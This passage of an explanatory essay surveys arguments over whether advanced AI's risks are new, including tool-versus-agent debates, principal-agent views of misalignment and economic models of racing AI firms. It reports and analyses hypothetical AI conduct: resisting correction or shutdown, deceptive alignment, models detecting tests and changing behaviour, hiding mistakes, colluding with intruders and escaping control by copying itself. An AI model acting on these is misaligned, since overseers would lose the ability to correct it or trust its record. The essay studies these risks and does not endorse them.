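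In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) doubts that collections of bounded services could compete. Powerful services are hard to make safe, and weak ones are hard to combine into something as good as a single general system. Many tasks also don't divide neatly. While writing about Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. A service that could coordinate all the others on any new task would need broad knowledge and long-term plans of its own, so it would look very much like the general agent that Drexler hoped to avoid.

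Language models are mostly evidence for Ngo's view on this point. Drexler thought it implausible that training a single system would be the best way to provide both witty conversation and skilful driving. Companies still use specialised systems for driving, but a single general model now handles conversation and many other jobs.

### Tools and agents

A related proposal is to build AI that only gives advice. Holden Karnofsky, then known for evaluating charities, suggested in 2011 that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which compares routes and displays the best one but lets the driver decide whether to take it. He called this a *tool*, as opposed to an *agent*, which works out the best action and carries it out.

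Branwen replies that people will prefer agents. Suppose a share trade takes two seconds, one for a program to choose it and one for a person to approve it. Even if a firm made the program instant, the approval would still take a second, so the firm could at most double its speed. A rival that drops the approval has no such limit. The person may also add little. In chess tournaments that paired people with computers, the human partners were useful at first, but from about 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided who lost.

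Users also have reason to want agents, since someone who asks for directions usually just wants to arrive. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise write in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for their book on superintelligence, that AI companies are trying to build agents because it makes business sense.

Drexler accepts part of this. He expects traders and armies to give AI control of tactical decisions, where speed is an advantage. But he thinks they have much less reason to give up strategic decisions, since more is at stake and people have time to judge the AI's advice. Ngo isn't reassured, because he thinks that once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI system's advice, the company has little reason to keep one, and it may give the system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

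The market so far supports Branwen's view, since the leading models increasingly work as agents. Much of that work, such as writing and running code, is tactical in Drexler's sense, so it doesn't settle the disagreement over strategy. But this trend does show that a safety plan can't rely on companies to choose tools when agents sell better.

### A boundary around three properties

Aguirre therefore wants the law to change those incentives. He thinks the worst risks come from systems that combine autonomy (acting with little supervision), generality (being able to do many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them very well). He would allow systems that have one or two of these properties and impose much heavier liability on any that have all three to a high degree.

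| System | What it lacks | Liability under Aguirre's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Generality | Ordinary, based on fault |
| Capable but limited personal assistant | High intelligence | Ordinary, based on fault |
| Expert model that only answers questions | Autonomy | Ordinary, based on fault |
| Autonomous expert at nearly everything | Nothing | Strict, and in some cases criminal |

Existing rules, such as those for cars, would still apply. To qualify for ordinary liability, the developer would have to show that its system lacked one of the properties or that people could reliably control it. Aguirre would also require licences and limit computing power. Any model could use at most 10²⁷ operations in total, more than any developer had used when he wrote, and 10²⁰ operations per second while it runs. The second limit would apply to connected systems as a whole, which partly deals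 with groups of agents that are harmless individually.

The boundary would be hard to maintain. Aguirre admits that improving one of the three properties tends to improve the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and intelligent system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Developers can turn a model that answers questions into an agent by adding software that lets it use tools and keep working. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model. The computing limits would also become less effective over time. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of general models, developers could match a model at the limit with about a sixteenth of the computation after three years.

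Systems inside the boundary could also do plenty of harm. Aguirre expects more convincing fraud and large job losses, and he wants strong restrictions on releasing powerful models to the public. He thinks these risks can be managed as other technologies' risks are. He also accepts that doing without more powerful AI would delay some medical cures.

### What the argument is worth now

The argument that narrow AI brings no wholly new challenge still applies to many systems, including hospital alarms, trading programs and self-driving cars. Governments can reasonably start from their existing rules for these systems, with exceptions for weapons and dangerous biology. But the argument doesn't cover the leading models, which are general and increasingly autonomous. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are not a counterexample to it, because they weren't narrow AI.

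The claim that narrow AI would bring no wholly new challenge can still help justify a boundary between narrow and general AI. If the risks of narrow AI are of known kinds and those of general AI are in dispute, there is some value in staying with narrow AI until people understand the disputed risks better. That would have been easier before companies began selling general agents. A strict boundary might now require them to withdraw products or give up improvements their customers expect, so its supporters need a stronger case than they would have needed in 2019.

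Showing that narrow AI brings no wholly new challenge isn't enough to show that general AI does. Narayanan and Kapoor think both are ordinary, and anyone who thinks general AI is different has to explain what generality and autonomy add.

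## The case that AI's risks are unlike those of earlier technologies

People who hold the discontinuity view usually agree that AI brings many familiar risks. Thompson calls *AI as Normal Technology* one of the best pieces of writing about AI he has seen, and thinks it fits much of the evidence so far. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe three dangers of an AI race. They count two as old, that a rival may win and that the race may start a war. Only the third, that people lose control of AI altogether, seems new to them.

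Writers who make this case differ in how sure they are of disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares state their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues don't think disaster is certain. They cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI is a large threat to humanity's existence or that it is no threat at all.

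Between them, these writers and the AI Futures Project claim that advanced AI is new in five ways.

| Claimed novelty | Nearest precedents | How different is AI? |
|---|---|---|
| It may pursue aims of its own and resist correction | Corporations, armies | In degree today; in kind if nobody could switch it off |
| Its abilities surprise its makers | New drugs | In degree |
| It can multiply at once | Pathogens, computer worms | In degree, except that the copies could plan |
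| It can speed up its own development | Nuclear chain reactions, tools that make better tools | In degree while the process needs people |
| One failure might be final | Nuclear war, asteroid strikes | In degree |

### Aims of its own

Developers train a modern AI model by rewarding the results they like, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so they know what it does but not why. Many different aims could lead to the same good behaviour in training, so a model may end up with an aim nobody intended, which becomes visible only in a new situation.

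The next step of the argument is that a system can achieve almost any aim more easily if it keeps running, has plenty of resources and doesn't let anyone change that aim. A capable enough system would therefore have a reason to resist correction, even if it bore people no ill will. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared such a system to the builders of a hydroelectric dam, who would flood an anthill on the site even though they don't hate ants.

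None of this requires AI to be conscious. *Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) calls something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. A driver who sees someone walk up to a crossing can predict the next few seconds better by assuming that the person wants to cross than by studying how their legs move. Assuming goals also helps to predict a chess program's moves, whatever is happening inside it.

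Corporations are the nearest precedent. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. According to the essay *Aligned to Whom*, a corporation that maximises shareholder returns is already a machine of this kind, with money in place of paperclips. But a corporation consists of people, who can resign, talk to journalists or go to prison, and it can do nothing if they all stop work. Today's AI systems depend on people about as much, because engineers can retrain them or switch them off. A system that could stop engineers from doing this would be fundamentally different from any corporation.

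Narayanan and Kapoor reply, in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that such a system would never get that far. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so one that takes orders too literally should fail early.

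This is a good answer to clumsy misalignment, but a weaker one to *deceptive alignment*, in which a system behaves well until it has enough power to do otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem, because developers can examine a model's internals and use better AI to help detect it. However, Rendall and colleagues report that leading models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. If a system can recognise tests, its record of good behaviour is weak evidence that it is aligned.

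The AI Futures Project also doubts that companies are as careful as the argument requires. In July 2025, an update to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, led it to call itself "MechaHitler" and post abuse for hours. The company withdrew the update and soon had Grok running again. Because the failure was obvious and someone acted on it the same day, the case is stronger evidence that companies test carelessly than that they fail to correct problems afterwards.

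Narayanan and Kapoor's other defence is security around the AI system. The AI Futures Project thinks this will work while AI is close to human level, and values it as a way to gain time. It compares the problem of securing more capable AI to espionage. Good passwords can protect an ordinary company, but an intelligence agency also has to make sure its own staff aren't working for the enemy. If the AI systems guarding a network are misaligned too, they may cooperate with the intruder.

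### Abilities that surprise their makers

According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply to Thompson, he also thinks AI is abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't know about. If a model can develop abilities that nobody planned, as GPT-4 did, and some of those are dangerous, nobody can list the dangers before building it. Carmakers don't have this problem, because cars don't develop abilities that nobody planned.

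Researchers disagree about how sudden these surprises are, and *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) cites work on both sides. Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities that appear in large models but not in smaller ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps in ability come from how researchers score the tests.

Suppose a test counts a sum as correct only if all five digits of the answer are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, gets 3% of the sums right. At 80% per digit it gets 33%, and at 95% it gets 77%. The model's arithmetic may have improved steadily while its test score rose sharply. Someone who had measured single digits could have predicted this. But people who use a model usually need the whole answer, and a criminal needs malware that works, so steady improvement in the underlying skill can still suddenly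 change what people can do with the model.

New drugs have long surprised their makers. Chemists often find that a compound works before they know how, and some side effects appear only after thousands of patients have taken it. After thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, governments required much stronger evidence before a drug could go on sale. AI differs in degree. It is harder to test because a drug trial can concentrate on a few uses, while a general model has no short list of uses to test. Still, the precedent doesn't support light regulation. Drug approval guards against harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, which is one of the features Kapoor and Narayanan consider extraordinary in a rule for AI.

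### Instant copies

Each new engineer takes more than twenty years to raise and educate. An AI model is expensive to train, but anyone with the file and enough computers can run another copy with the same skills. The AI Futures Project imagines systems as capable as "Einstein, Mozart, and Machiavelli all rolled into one", working much faster than people and in any number. Copying also makes it harder to stop a system that has escaped its developer's control. Rendall and colleagues expect that a superintelligent system could spread over the internet as computer viruses do, so unplugging one machine would do little to stop it.

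Pathogens have always multiplied without anyone's permission, and they evolve resistance to drugs. Computer worms are a closer precedent for AI. In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the viral spread of malware was also unprecedented, and that worms did billions of dollars of damage before people learned to defend against them.

AI copies would have some weaknesses that computer worms lack. A worm can run on almost any unpatched computer, while a leading AI model needs a lot of specialised hardware, which is harder to take over unnoticed. Developers can also correct every copy they control at once, as Waymo does when it updates its cars. But an ordinary worm repeats the same attack until somebody blocks it, while a capable agent could look for another way in and divide the search among its copies. No earlier technology combined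 replication with planning, though each has precedents.

### AI that speeds up its own development

Thompson writes that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". AI research is mostly intellectual work on computers, the kind of work AI does best. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates a 60% chance that this leads to recursive self-improvement by 2028.

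AI that improves AI leads to an explosion in ability only if it gets better at research faster than the research gets harder. Suppose the first doubling of a system's ability takes a year. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, there is an explosion, and ten doublings take just under two years. Without an explosion, ten doublings take ten years if each takes a year, or 1,023 years if each takes twice as long as the one before.

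A nuclear chain reaction has a similar threshold. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction grows if each split causes more than one other on average, and dies out if it causes fewer than one. Physicists can calculate where this threshold lies for a given piece of uranium. Nobody can do that for AI research, because its progress depends partly on ideas that nobody has had yet.

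Slower feedback of this kind is common, since people have always used tools to make better tools. Robin Hanson argues in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Overcoming Bias) that most innovations in history were small and spread over many industries, so even the largest ended up benefiting most of the world. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI research already relies heavily on AI, and they expect this reliance to grow gradually. They also doubt that more research means proportionally more progress. A study of more than a billion citations found that it is harder for new ideas to break through in fields that publish more papers.

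The AI Futures Project agrees that the change will be gradual, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. It compares the change, though, to the face of Mount Everest, which is also gradual and which you still wouldn't want to ski down. The two sides disagree mainly about how fast the change will be. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to. This is evidence that the feedback is real, but a single doubling is consistent with any of the three paths.

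In every earlier case of tools improving tools, people had to design the next tool, learn to use it and pay for it, which limited how fast the tools improved and gave people chances to stop. AI will differ from those cases only in degree as long as AI research needs people for some essential step. If it no longer needed them, there would be no good historical guide to how fast it could go.

### A failure that might be final

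Engineers usually learn from failures, including bad ones. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this won't work for superintelligence. Early tests can only show how a system behaves while it is too weak to stop people from correcting it. If the first test of a system strong enough to stop them goes badly, they can't fix it and try again. The AI Futures Project likewise says people may get "exactly one chance". Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test as much as they like on the ground but can't reach after launch.

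Other dangers have this feature. A large asteroid could end civilisation, and so perhaps could a nuclear war or an engineered disease. Governments have lived with nuclear weapons since 1945 without being able to learn from a full-scale nuclear war. It is more unusual for private companies to create such a danger, if that is what they are doing, while selling a useful product to a billion people.

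In the 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied that an AI system couldn't survive without people to mine the metals, run the power stations and make the chips. A system that wiped out humanity would destroy what keeps it running, and a superintelligent one would presumably know that. This would change only if the whole supply chain ran without human workers. Getting there would take a long time, and each major step would give people a chance to intervene.

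These checkpoints are useful because anyone can see a factory or a mine. But they apply to extinction, and people could lose control of AI without dying out. A system that needed human workers might pay them, deceive them or make itself useful to one government against another. Richards and colleagues consider manipulation and recommend treating it like email fraud, by training people and building software to catch it. Those measures are sensible against today's scams, but an intelligent adversary with years to prepare would be much harder to defend against.

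### Misalignment as a principal-agent problem

Economists already have a theory for agents that pursue their own aims. A *principal-agent problem* arises when one party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent, whose interests differ and whose conduct the principal can't fully observe. For example, a shop's manager might prefer taking long lunches to increasing the owner's profits.

Korinek and Balwit divide delegating a task to AI into three steps, each of which can go wrong. A person has to work out what she wants and convey it to the system, and the system has to turn it into the right actions. In one of their examples, a man tells his phone to "call Jon" at 11 p.m., meaning his brother Jonathan, and it calls his boss. In another, a designer removes race from the data for a hiring program, but the program learns to discriminate through names and addresses.

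An employer normally has to accept a worker's goals and design incentives around them, whereas an AI developer can try to shape the AI's goals. Korinek and Balwit think these situations are more alike than they seem. Parents, religions and armies all try to shape people's goals, and programmers often have to work around the limits of a system they can't fully change.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extends principal-agent theory to AI agents that secretly pursue hidden goals. It argues that some of the new terms, such as "deferred subversion", describe behaviour that economists had already defined in studying how to design rules for self-interested people.

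Hanson uses the same literature to argue against alarm. He was replying to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who fears that AI systems will pursue whatever is easy to measure, such as profits or fewer complaints to the police, until people can no longer steer society. Hanson answers that economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, but greater intelligence isn't one of them. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, who still gain only modest *agency rents*, the extra income they get because the principal can't see everything. He doubts that a twelve-year-old king or queen would be worse off with cleverer advisers.

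Edward V became king of England in 1483, at the age of twelve. His uncle Richard, who was supposed to protect him, took the throne within three months, and the boy disappeared. Other child monarchs did much better, so this case is weak evidence about the average. But a child ruler's safety depends heavily on whether other adults can and will restrain the adviser, and who could punish the adviser may matter more than how intelligent the adviser is.

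Carlier and Davidson make two objections to Hanson in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*. The first is that Christiano's scenario doesn't require unusually large rents. AI systems could earn ordinary rents, accumulate them, and eventually have more influence over the future than people do, even if people had become richer. The second is that economists' models rarely include an agent more intelligent than its principal. Even a perfectly rational manager in these models chooses from a list of actions that the owner also knows, while a superintelligent system might do something that isn't on the list.

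Hanson's own list of what makes agents harder to manage also seems to weaken his argument. It includes hidden information and easy coordination between agents. Nobody can yet read most of what happens inside a large model, and copies of the same model are well placed to coordinate.

### When sanctions don't work

The theory describes misalignment well, but its usual remedies may not work on AI. An employer who catches only some cheats can still deter others if the penalty is large enough. Losing a good job is often penalty enough, and courts can send people to prison for worse offences.

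It is hard to say what would count as a penalty for an AI system. It owns nothing that a court could take, and prison would not work as a punishment for a file that people can copy. Its training rewards look a little like wages, but a wage gives a worker a reason to do the job, while a training reward changes the system so that it is more likely to repeat what it did.

A developer's threat to delete or retrain an AI system has an effect only if the system's aims give it a reason to avoid this. Such a system also has a reason to hide its mistakes and resist being switched off, which is the danger the threat was meant to remove. Employees who fear dismissal hide things too, but they can't copy themselves elsewhere to escape it. If AI systems could earn and keep money, courts could take it from them, but the systems could also accumulate influence in the way that worries Christiano.

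Kolt, a law professor, likewise thinks incentives, monitoring and enforcement might all fail for agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, quickly and on a large scale. He considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling goods online. An employee given the same instruction would know without being told that fraud was forbidden, and would risk their career by committing it. Kolt wants new technical and legal arrangements that make agents' activities visible and settle who is liable for them.

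Nobody can usefully sue an AI system, so the law has to work through the people behind it, and misalignment can then be an externality. Korinek and Balwit distinguish *direct alignment*, in which a system does what its operator wants, from *social alignment*, in which it also takes account of everyone else it affects. In their example, a man called Mark has a program that recommends posts to keep people on a social network, and it makes politics more polarised. If Mark finds out and carries on, the program is directly aligned and the polarisation is an ordinary externality, which a tax could make him take into account. If he is dismayed because he never wanted this, the program is not directly aligned either.

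A tax does less for the dismayed Mark, who already wants to fix the program and may not know how. It can't give him a solution that doesn't exist yet, but it could make him test more or delay the launch. Making developers pay for the harm they cause therefore helps with misalignment as long as they can find the problem, or at least choose to wait, and could afford the damages.

Korinek and Balwit also propose rules that apply directly to AI systems. A regulator can test a lending program for bias by running thousands of cases through it, which is much harder to do with individual loan officers. Such rules could catch both careless and dishonest operators. But someone still has to solve the original alignment problem of making the system obey the rules, including when no one is checking.

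### Are these risks speculative?

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative risk*, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero but could find out through more research. Early in 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was already either on course to hit or not, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. No measurement can settle whether there will be a nuclear war in the next decade, because that depends on events that haven't happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor think misalignment is more like the asteroid, since the case for expecting it rests on assumptions about AI that researchers can test.

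They also object to multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous loss and basing policy on the result. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and poker players can calculate their odds from the deck. Estimates of AI risk have no such basis, and they often differ by a factor of ten or more. Richards and colleagues compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God, because a large enough loss outweighs everything else however unlikely it is.

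The AI Futures Project disputes the distinction. Forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor also take seriously the risk that AI will erode social trust, though nobody has a precise model of that risk either.

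The project also argues that people shouldn't ignore a risk because it is speculative. In early March 2020, some observers expected COVID-19 to keep spreading exponentially, while others thought a global disaster depended on too many assumptions. Other scares came to nothing, such as the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, which the project also mentions. It claims only that great uncertainty isn't a reason to act as if safety were certain.

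Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction points to a real difference, because research can reduce some kinds of uncertainty much more than others. But that difference is a reason to do the research quickly, and perhaps to take easily reversed precautions in the meantime. Astronomers kept watching the asteroid YR4 because the risk might not have been zero. They also knew it couldn't arrive for seven years, and nobody has a date like that for AI.

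## Whether a shared danger slows a race between AI firms

A company that loses an ordinary race loses customers or a patent. In a race to build very powerful AI, a disaster might destroy the company that caused it, its rivals and everyone else. Because no market is worth that loss, it seems natural to expect the companies to slow down voluntarily.

Some leaders of AI firms say they would like to slow down. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with these remarks and ask what makes such an agreement so hard.

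In the race that Armstrong and his co-authors modeled in 2013, every team also stood to lose everything in a disaster, and the teams still cut safety. But those teams chose once and couldn't react to each other. Several newer models allow reactions or change what the teams stand to lose, and their results differ on how much the danger restrains anyone. Much of the difference comes from the models' assumptions about what a rival will do when a company holds back.

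### If the rival will go ahead anyway

Suppose two companies could each release a powerful AI system now, at a cost of 10. The system has a 60% chance of being safe, in which case it is worth 100 to the company that releases first and nothing to the other. If it isn't safe, both companies lose 200. A company that releases first therefore loses 30 on average (60 − 80 − 10 = −30), while one that lets its rival go first loses 80 on average, which is 50 more.

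If the disaster were ten times worse, going first would be worth −750 and coming second −800. The difference would still be 50, because the expected loss from a disaster is the same in both cases and cancels out.

This is the main result of Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first released in December 2025. Tan writes mostly about states, but the algebra works equally well for firms. A player prefers going first to coming second if the prize is larger than

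I / ((1 − 2S)π)

where I is the cost of releasing the system, π is the chance that it is safe, and S is the share of the prize that goes to the loser. The size of the disaster doesn't appear anywhere. In the example, any prize above 17 is enough to make a company go first, although going first doesn't pay on average unless the prize is above 150. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If the disaster costs 2,000 instead of 200, the bottom of this range stays at 17 and the top rises to 1,350.

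Fear of a disaster can even speed up the race. Suppose a company thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its less careful rival's only 50%. Going first would then cut the risk of a disaster from 50% to 40%. That adds 20 to the value of winning if a disaster would mean a loss of 200, and 200 if the loss would be 2,000. The companies most afraid of a disaster may therefore be the most eager to win. Tan thinks the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified racing in roughly this way.

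The weak point is the −80 for coming second, which assumes that if one company waits, the other releases its system at once, with the same chance of disaster. If both waited, each would get 0, which is better than −30, and the size of the disaster would matter a great deal. Tan contrasts AI with nuclear deterrence, where a larger disaster makes a first strike less attractive. But Tan assumes that a country that waits will survive, while an AI company that waits will see its rival go ahead. So the contrast comes largely from these different assumptions.

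Tan defends this by saying that the AI race is already under way, so each player should take its rival's speed as given. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, whom Tan cites, model the decision before a race begins and find that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Which model fits AI better depends on whether a company that slowed down today could expect its rivals to respond.

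### If the rival can see you stop

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms keep improving their technology until each chooses to stop for good. More advanced technology carries a higher *hazard*, the chance per unit of time that a disaster wipes out both firms' profits. The hazard ends only when both firms have stopped.

Suppose a month of progress raises a firm's profits by 3% because customers will pay more for a better product, and by another 2% because it takes customers from a rival that makes no progress. A disaster would destroy all future profits, so a 5% monthly chance of disaster cancels a 5% gain. Once the chance reaches 5%, each firm would rather stop if the other does too. If one stops, the other sees it and has no reason to continue. Both know this, so neither has to fear stopping first. A monopolist has no rival to take customers from, so it would stop at 3%.

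Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that when each firm can immediately see the other stop, they always stop between the point where a monopolist would and the point where a firm would if it thought its rival's technology was frozen. A greater hazard lowers both limits. So the shared danger slows the race, and Tan's cancellation disappears, because stopping changes what the rival does.

These limits protect only the firms' profits. A 5% chance of disaster each month amounts to a 46% chance over a year. If the disaster would also kill people who own no shares in either firm, those people would want both firms to stop much earlier. So even when the firms restrain themselves, they still impose an ordinary externality on others.

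The result also depends on how quickly each firm sees its rival stop. If the news takes time, a firm that stops first loses customers while the danger continues, so each would rather stop second. When the news travels fairly quickly, the firms race past the upper limit by about as long as it takes to arrive. When it travels slowly enough, both may race until disaster strikes. In one numerical example, with time measured in years, disaster comes after one year of racing on average. Racing can then continue until disaster only if firms take more than 15 years on average to notice that a rival has stopped.

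Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be unwilling to stop whatever happens. With the same numbers and an average delay of two years, both firms race to disaster if each puts the chance that the other is willing to stop below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, both may stop immediately or both may race forever, depending on what they expect of each other. Above 17%, endless racing is no longer stable. These thresholds are low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much to the firms as racing on.

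When trust is low, faster news of whether a rival has stopped doesn't always help, because it also makes it easier for each firm to wait for proof before stopping. If each firm sees an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop, they can stop together when the news takes more than about 2.3 years, but not when it takes between seven months and 2.3 years. Below seven months, endless racing again becomes unsustainable. An inspection system that speeds up the news, but not by enough, could therefore make matters worse, at least between firms that hardly trust each other.

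In the same economists' later model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can choose any speed and can pause while safety research catches up. They race if the hazard is low, but if it is moderate, either racing or slowing down together can be stable. Greater danger and faster progress in safety both favour slowing down, which is again the opposite of Tan's result.

### More firms and less safety

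It is harder to believe that everyone will stop when there are more than two firms. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety on the way to general AI. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, so the AI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them.

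In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains why firms don't leave the race. A disaster would hit them whether they took part or not, so they "may as well participate" and hope to win. This is Tan's cancellation again, but here it depends on there being few enough firms that winning is still worth something to each of them.

The critical number also affects what governments should do about computing power. Giving every firm more resources always brings general AI sooner, but its effect on the risk of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. In some markets with few firms, extra resources can make AI safer, so limiting computing power there could make a disaster more likely.

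Models differ, though, on how the number of firms affects recklessness. Polborn (2025) found that additional players make a race less reckless, and that the danger arises when a second competitor joins the first. In that model, everyone matches the most reckless player. The 2026 paper, which Polborn co-wrote, used a different set-up and found the opposite. Whether merging AI companies would improve safety therefore depends heavily on which set-up is closer to the real industry.

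### If a bad launch can be undone

These disasters are all final, but many AI failures aren't, and a company can withdraw a product that turns out to be harmful. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) considers two firms that can each launch now or run more tests and launch later. A launch reveals whether the product is safe, and a firm that launches an unsafe one pays for only part of the harm.

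Launching first brings a larger share of the market, so firms may launch too early. This is more likely when their products are built in similar ways, because a firm whose own product is safe can then expect its rival's to be safe too. A head start is worth most when the rival's product is safe, since otherwise there is no rival to stay ahead of.

But similar products also let firms learn from each other's accidents. If tests are unreliable, each firm may wait to see what goes wrong when the other launches. Choi and colleagues find that as the chance of an unsafe product rises, the typical problem changes from launching too early to waiting too long. When the chance is high enough, neither firm launches early, whether or not they compete.

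"Too early" and "too long" here are judged by the firms' joint profit. When the harm to society is large, it is usually best for both firms to wait, so free-riding on a rival's experiment may do the public some good. Competition probably restrains firms best when mistakes are visible and reversible, as they mostly are with self-driving cars. If the experiment ends in a disaster that nobody can undo, the firm that waited learns nothing useful.

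### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to calculate how much a race speeds up AI development. In the model, three companies go through a *takeoff period*, which starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable, always spends 5% on safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. If all three spend 50% on capability, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

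Going slower gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also adds months in which dangerous systems are around. Gan calls the net reduction in danger from one more month of delay the *value of a month*. It is easiest to measure in points of cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly hazards. The 18-month race has 139 points, which corresponds to the 75% chance of catastrophe. At that speed, one more month of delay by all three companies would remove about 8.3 points.

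A company that delays alone makes only its own research safer, and that research accounts for a third of the danger. The delay therefore lowers the danger by about 2.8 points, which makes the company's own future worth about 2.8% more. But the delay also costs the company 0.25% because later profits are worth less than earlier ones, and another 2.5% because it is less likely to win the commercial lead. This lead is the prize in Gan's model and makes up half of what the industry stands to gain. The costs equal the benefit, so the company has no reason to go any slower.

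Under a common rule, all three companies delay together. One of them still wins the prize, so the industry loses only the 0.25% for each month of delay. Waiting is worthwhile until another month would cut the chance of catastrophe by just 0.25 percentage points, which happens when the takeoff lasts 69 months. By then the companies spend almost nothing on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

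| Who sets the pace | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing companies | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing companies | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing companies | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies, prize doesn't depend on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |

If only one company adopts the common rule's pace, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful that one firm's credible commitment will make its rivals slow down. In Gan's model, the response depends on the prize, and a small step back by one company has almost no effect on the others.

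Removing the prize first would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, so by that measure the prize explains most of the race. If companies still competed for the prize but each took full account of the danger from its own research, the chance would fall from 75% to 33%. The prize and the failure to take full account of the danger strengthen each other's effects, so it is hard to say how much of the race is due to either one.

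Gan also finds that companies would slow to the common rule's pace if they all immediately published every finding about capabilities, because none could get ahead by rushing. In practice, companies publish with delays and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend 50% on capability research, then chose how strongly the prize rewards speed so that the model would produce that figure. None of these figures is a forecast. The calculation shows how strongly the prize would have to reward speed if the scenario were right, but it can't show that real companies race because of the prize.

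Different inputs change the answer a lot. If racing brings a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to 4%, so the rule removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, the calibration fails because no strength of prize makes companies settle at 50%. Companies can still race in these cases. With a 9-month takeoff and the original prize, for example, they spend as much as they can on capability. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median chances of catastrophe of 5% to 10%. Those would be too low for the calibration to work, although the estimates don't assume a fast takeoff.

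In this model, how much a company slows down depends on how much safer AI becomes during a delay, which is different from how dangerous AI is. This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers above. If safety research achieved nothing, waiting would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the companies down. Within the model, someone who thinks AI is terribly dangerous but that more time wouldn't help has no reason to want a slower race.

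### What the models disagree about

| Model | If one firm holds back | Does greater danger slow the race? |
|---|---|---|
| Tan | Its rival goes ahead | No |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Its rival may stop too | Yes, if firms see each other stop and have some trust |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Its rivals slow down somewhat | Not enough to stop a crowded race |
| Choi and colleagues | It can learn from its rival's launch | Yes, once the danger is high enough |
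| Gan | Its rivals slow down a little, or not at all | Only if delay makes AI safer |

Companies behave much as Tan predicts if they expect no response from their rivals, but may be able to stop racing if they expect one. We can't work out mathematically which expectation is right, but we can watch how people behave when they race.

### People in a laboratory race

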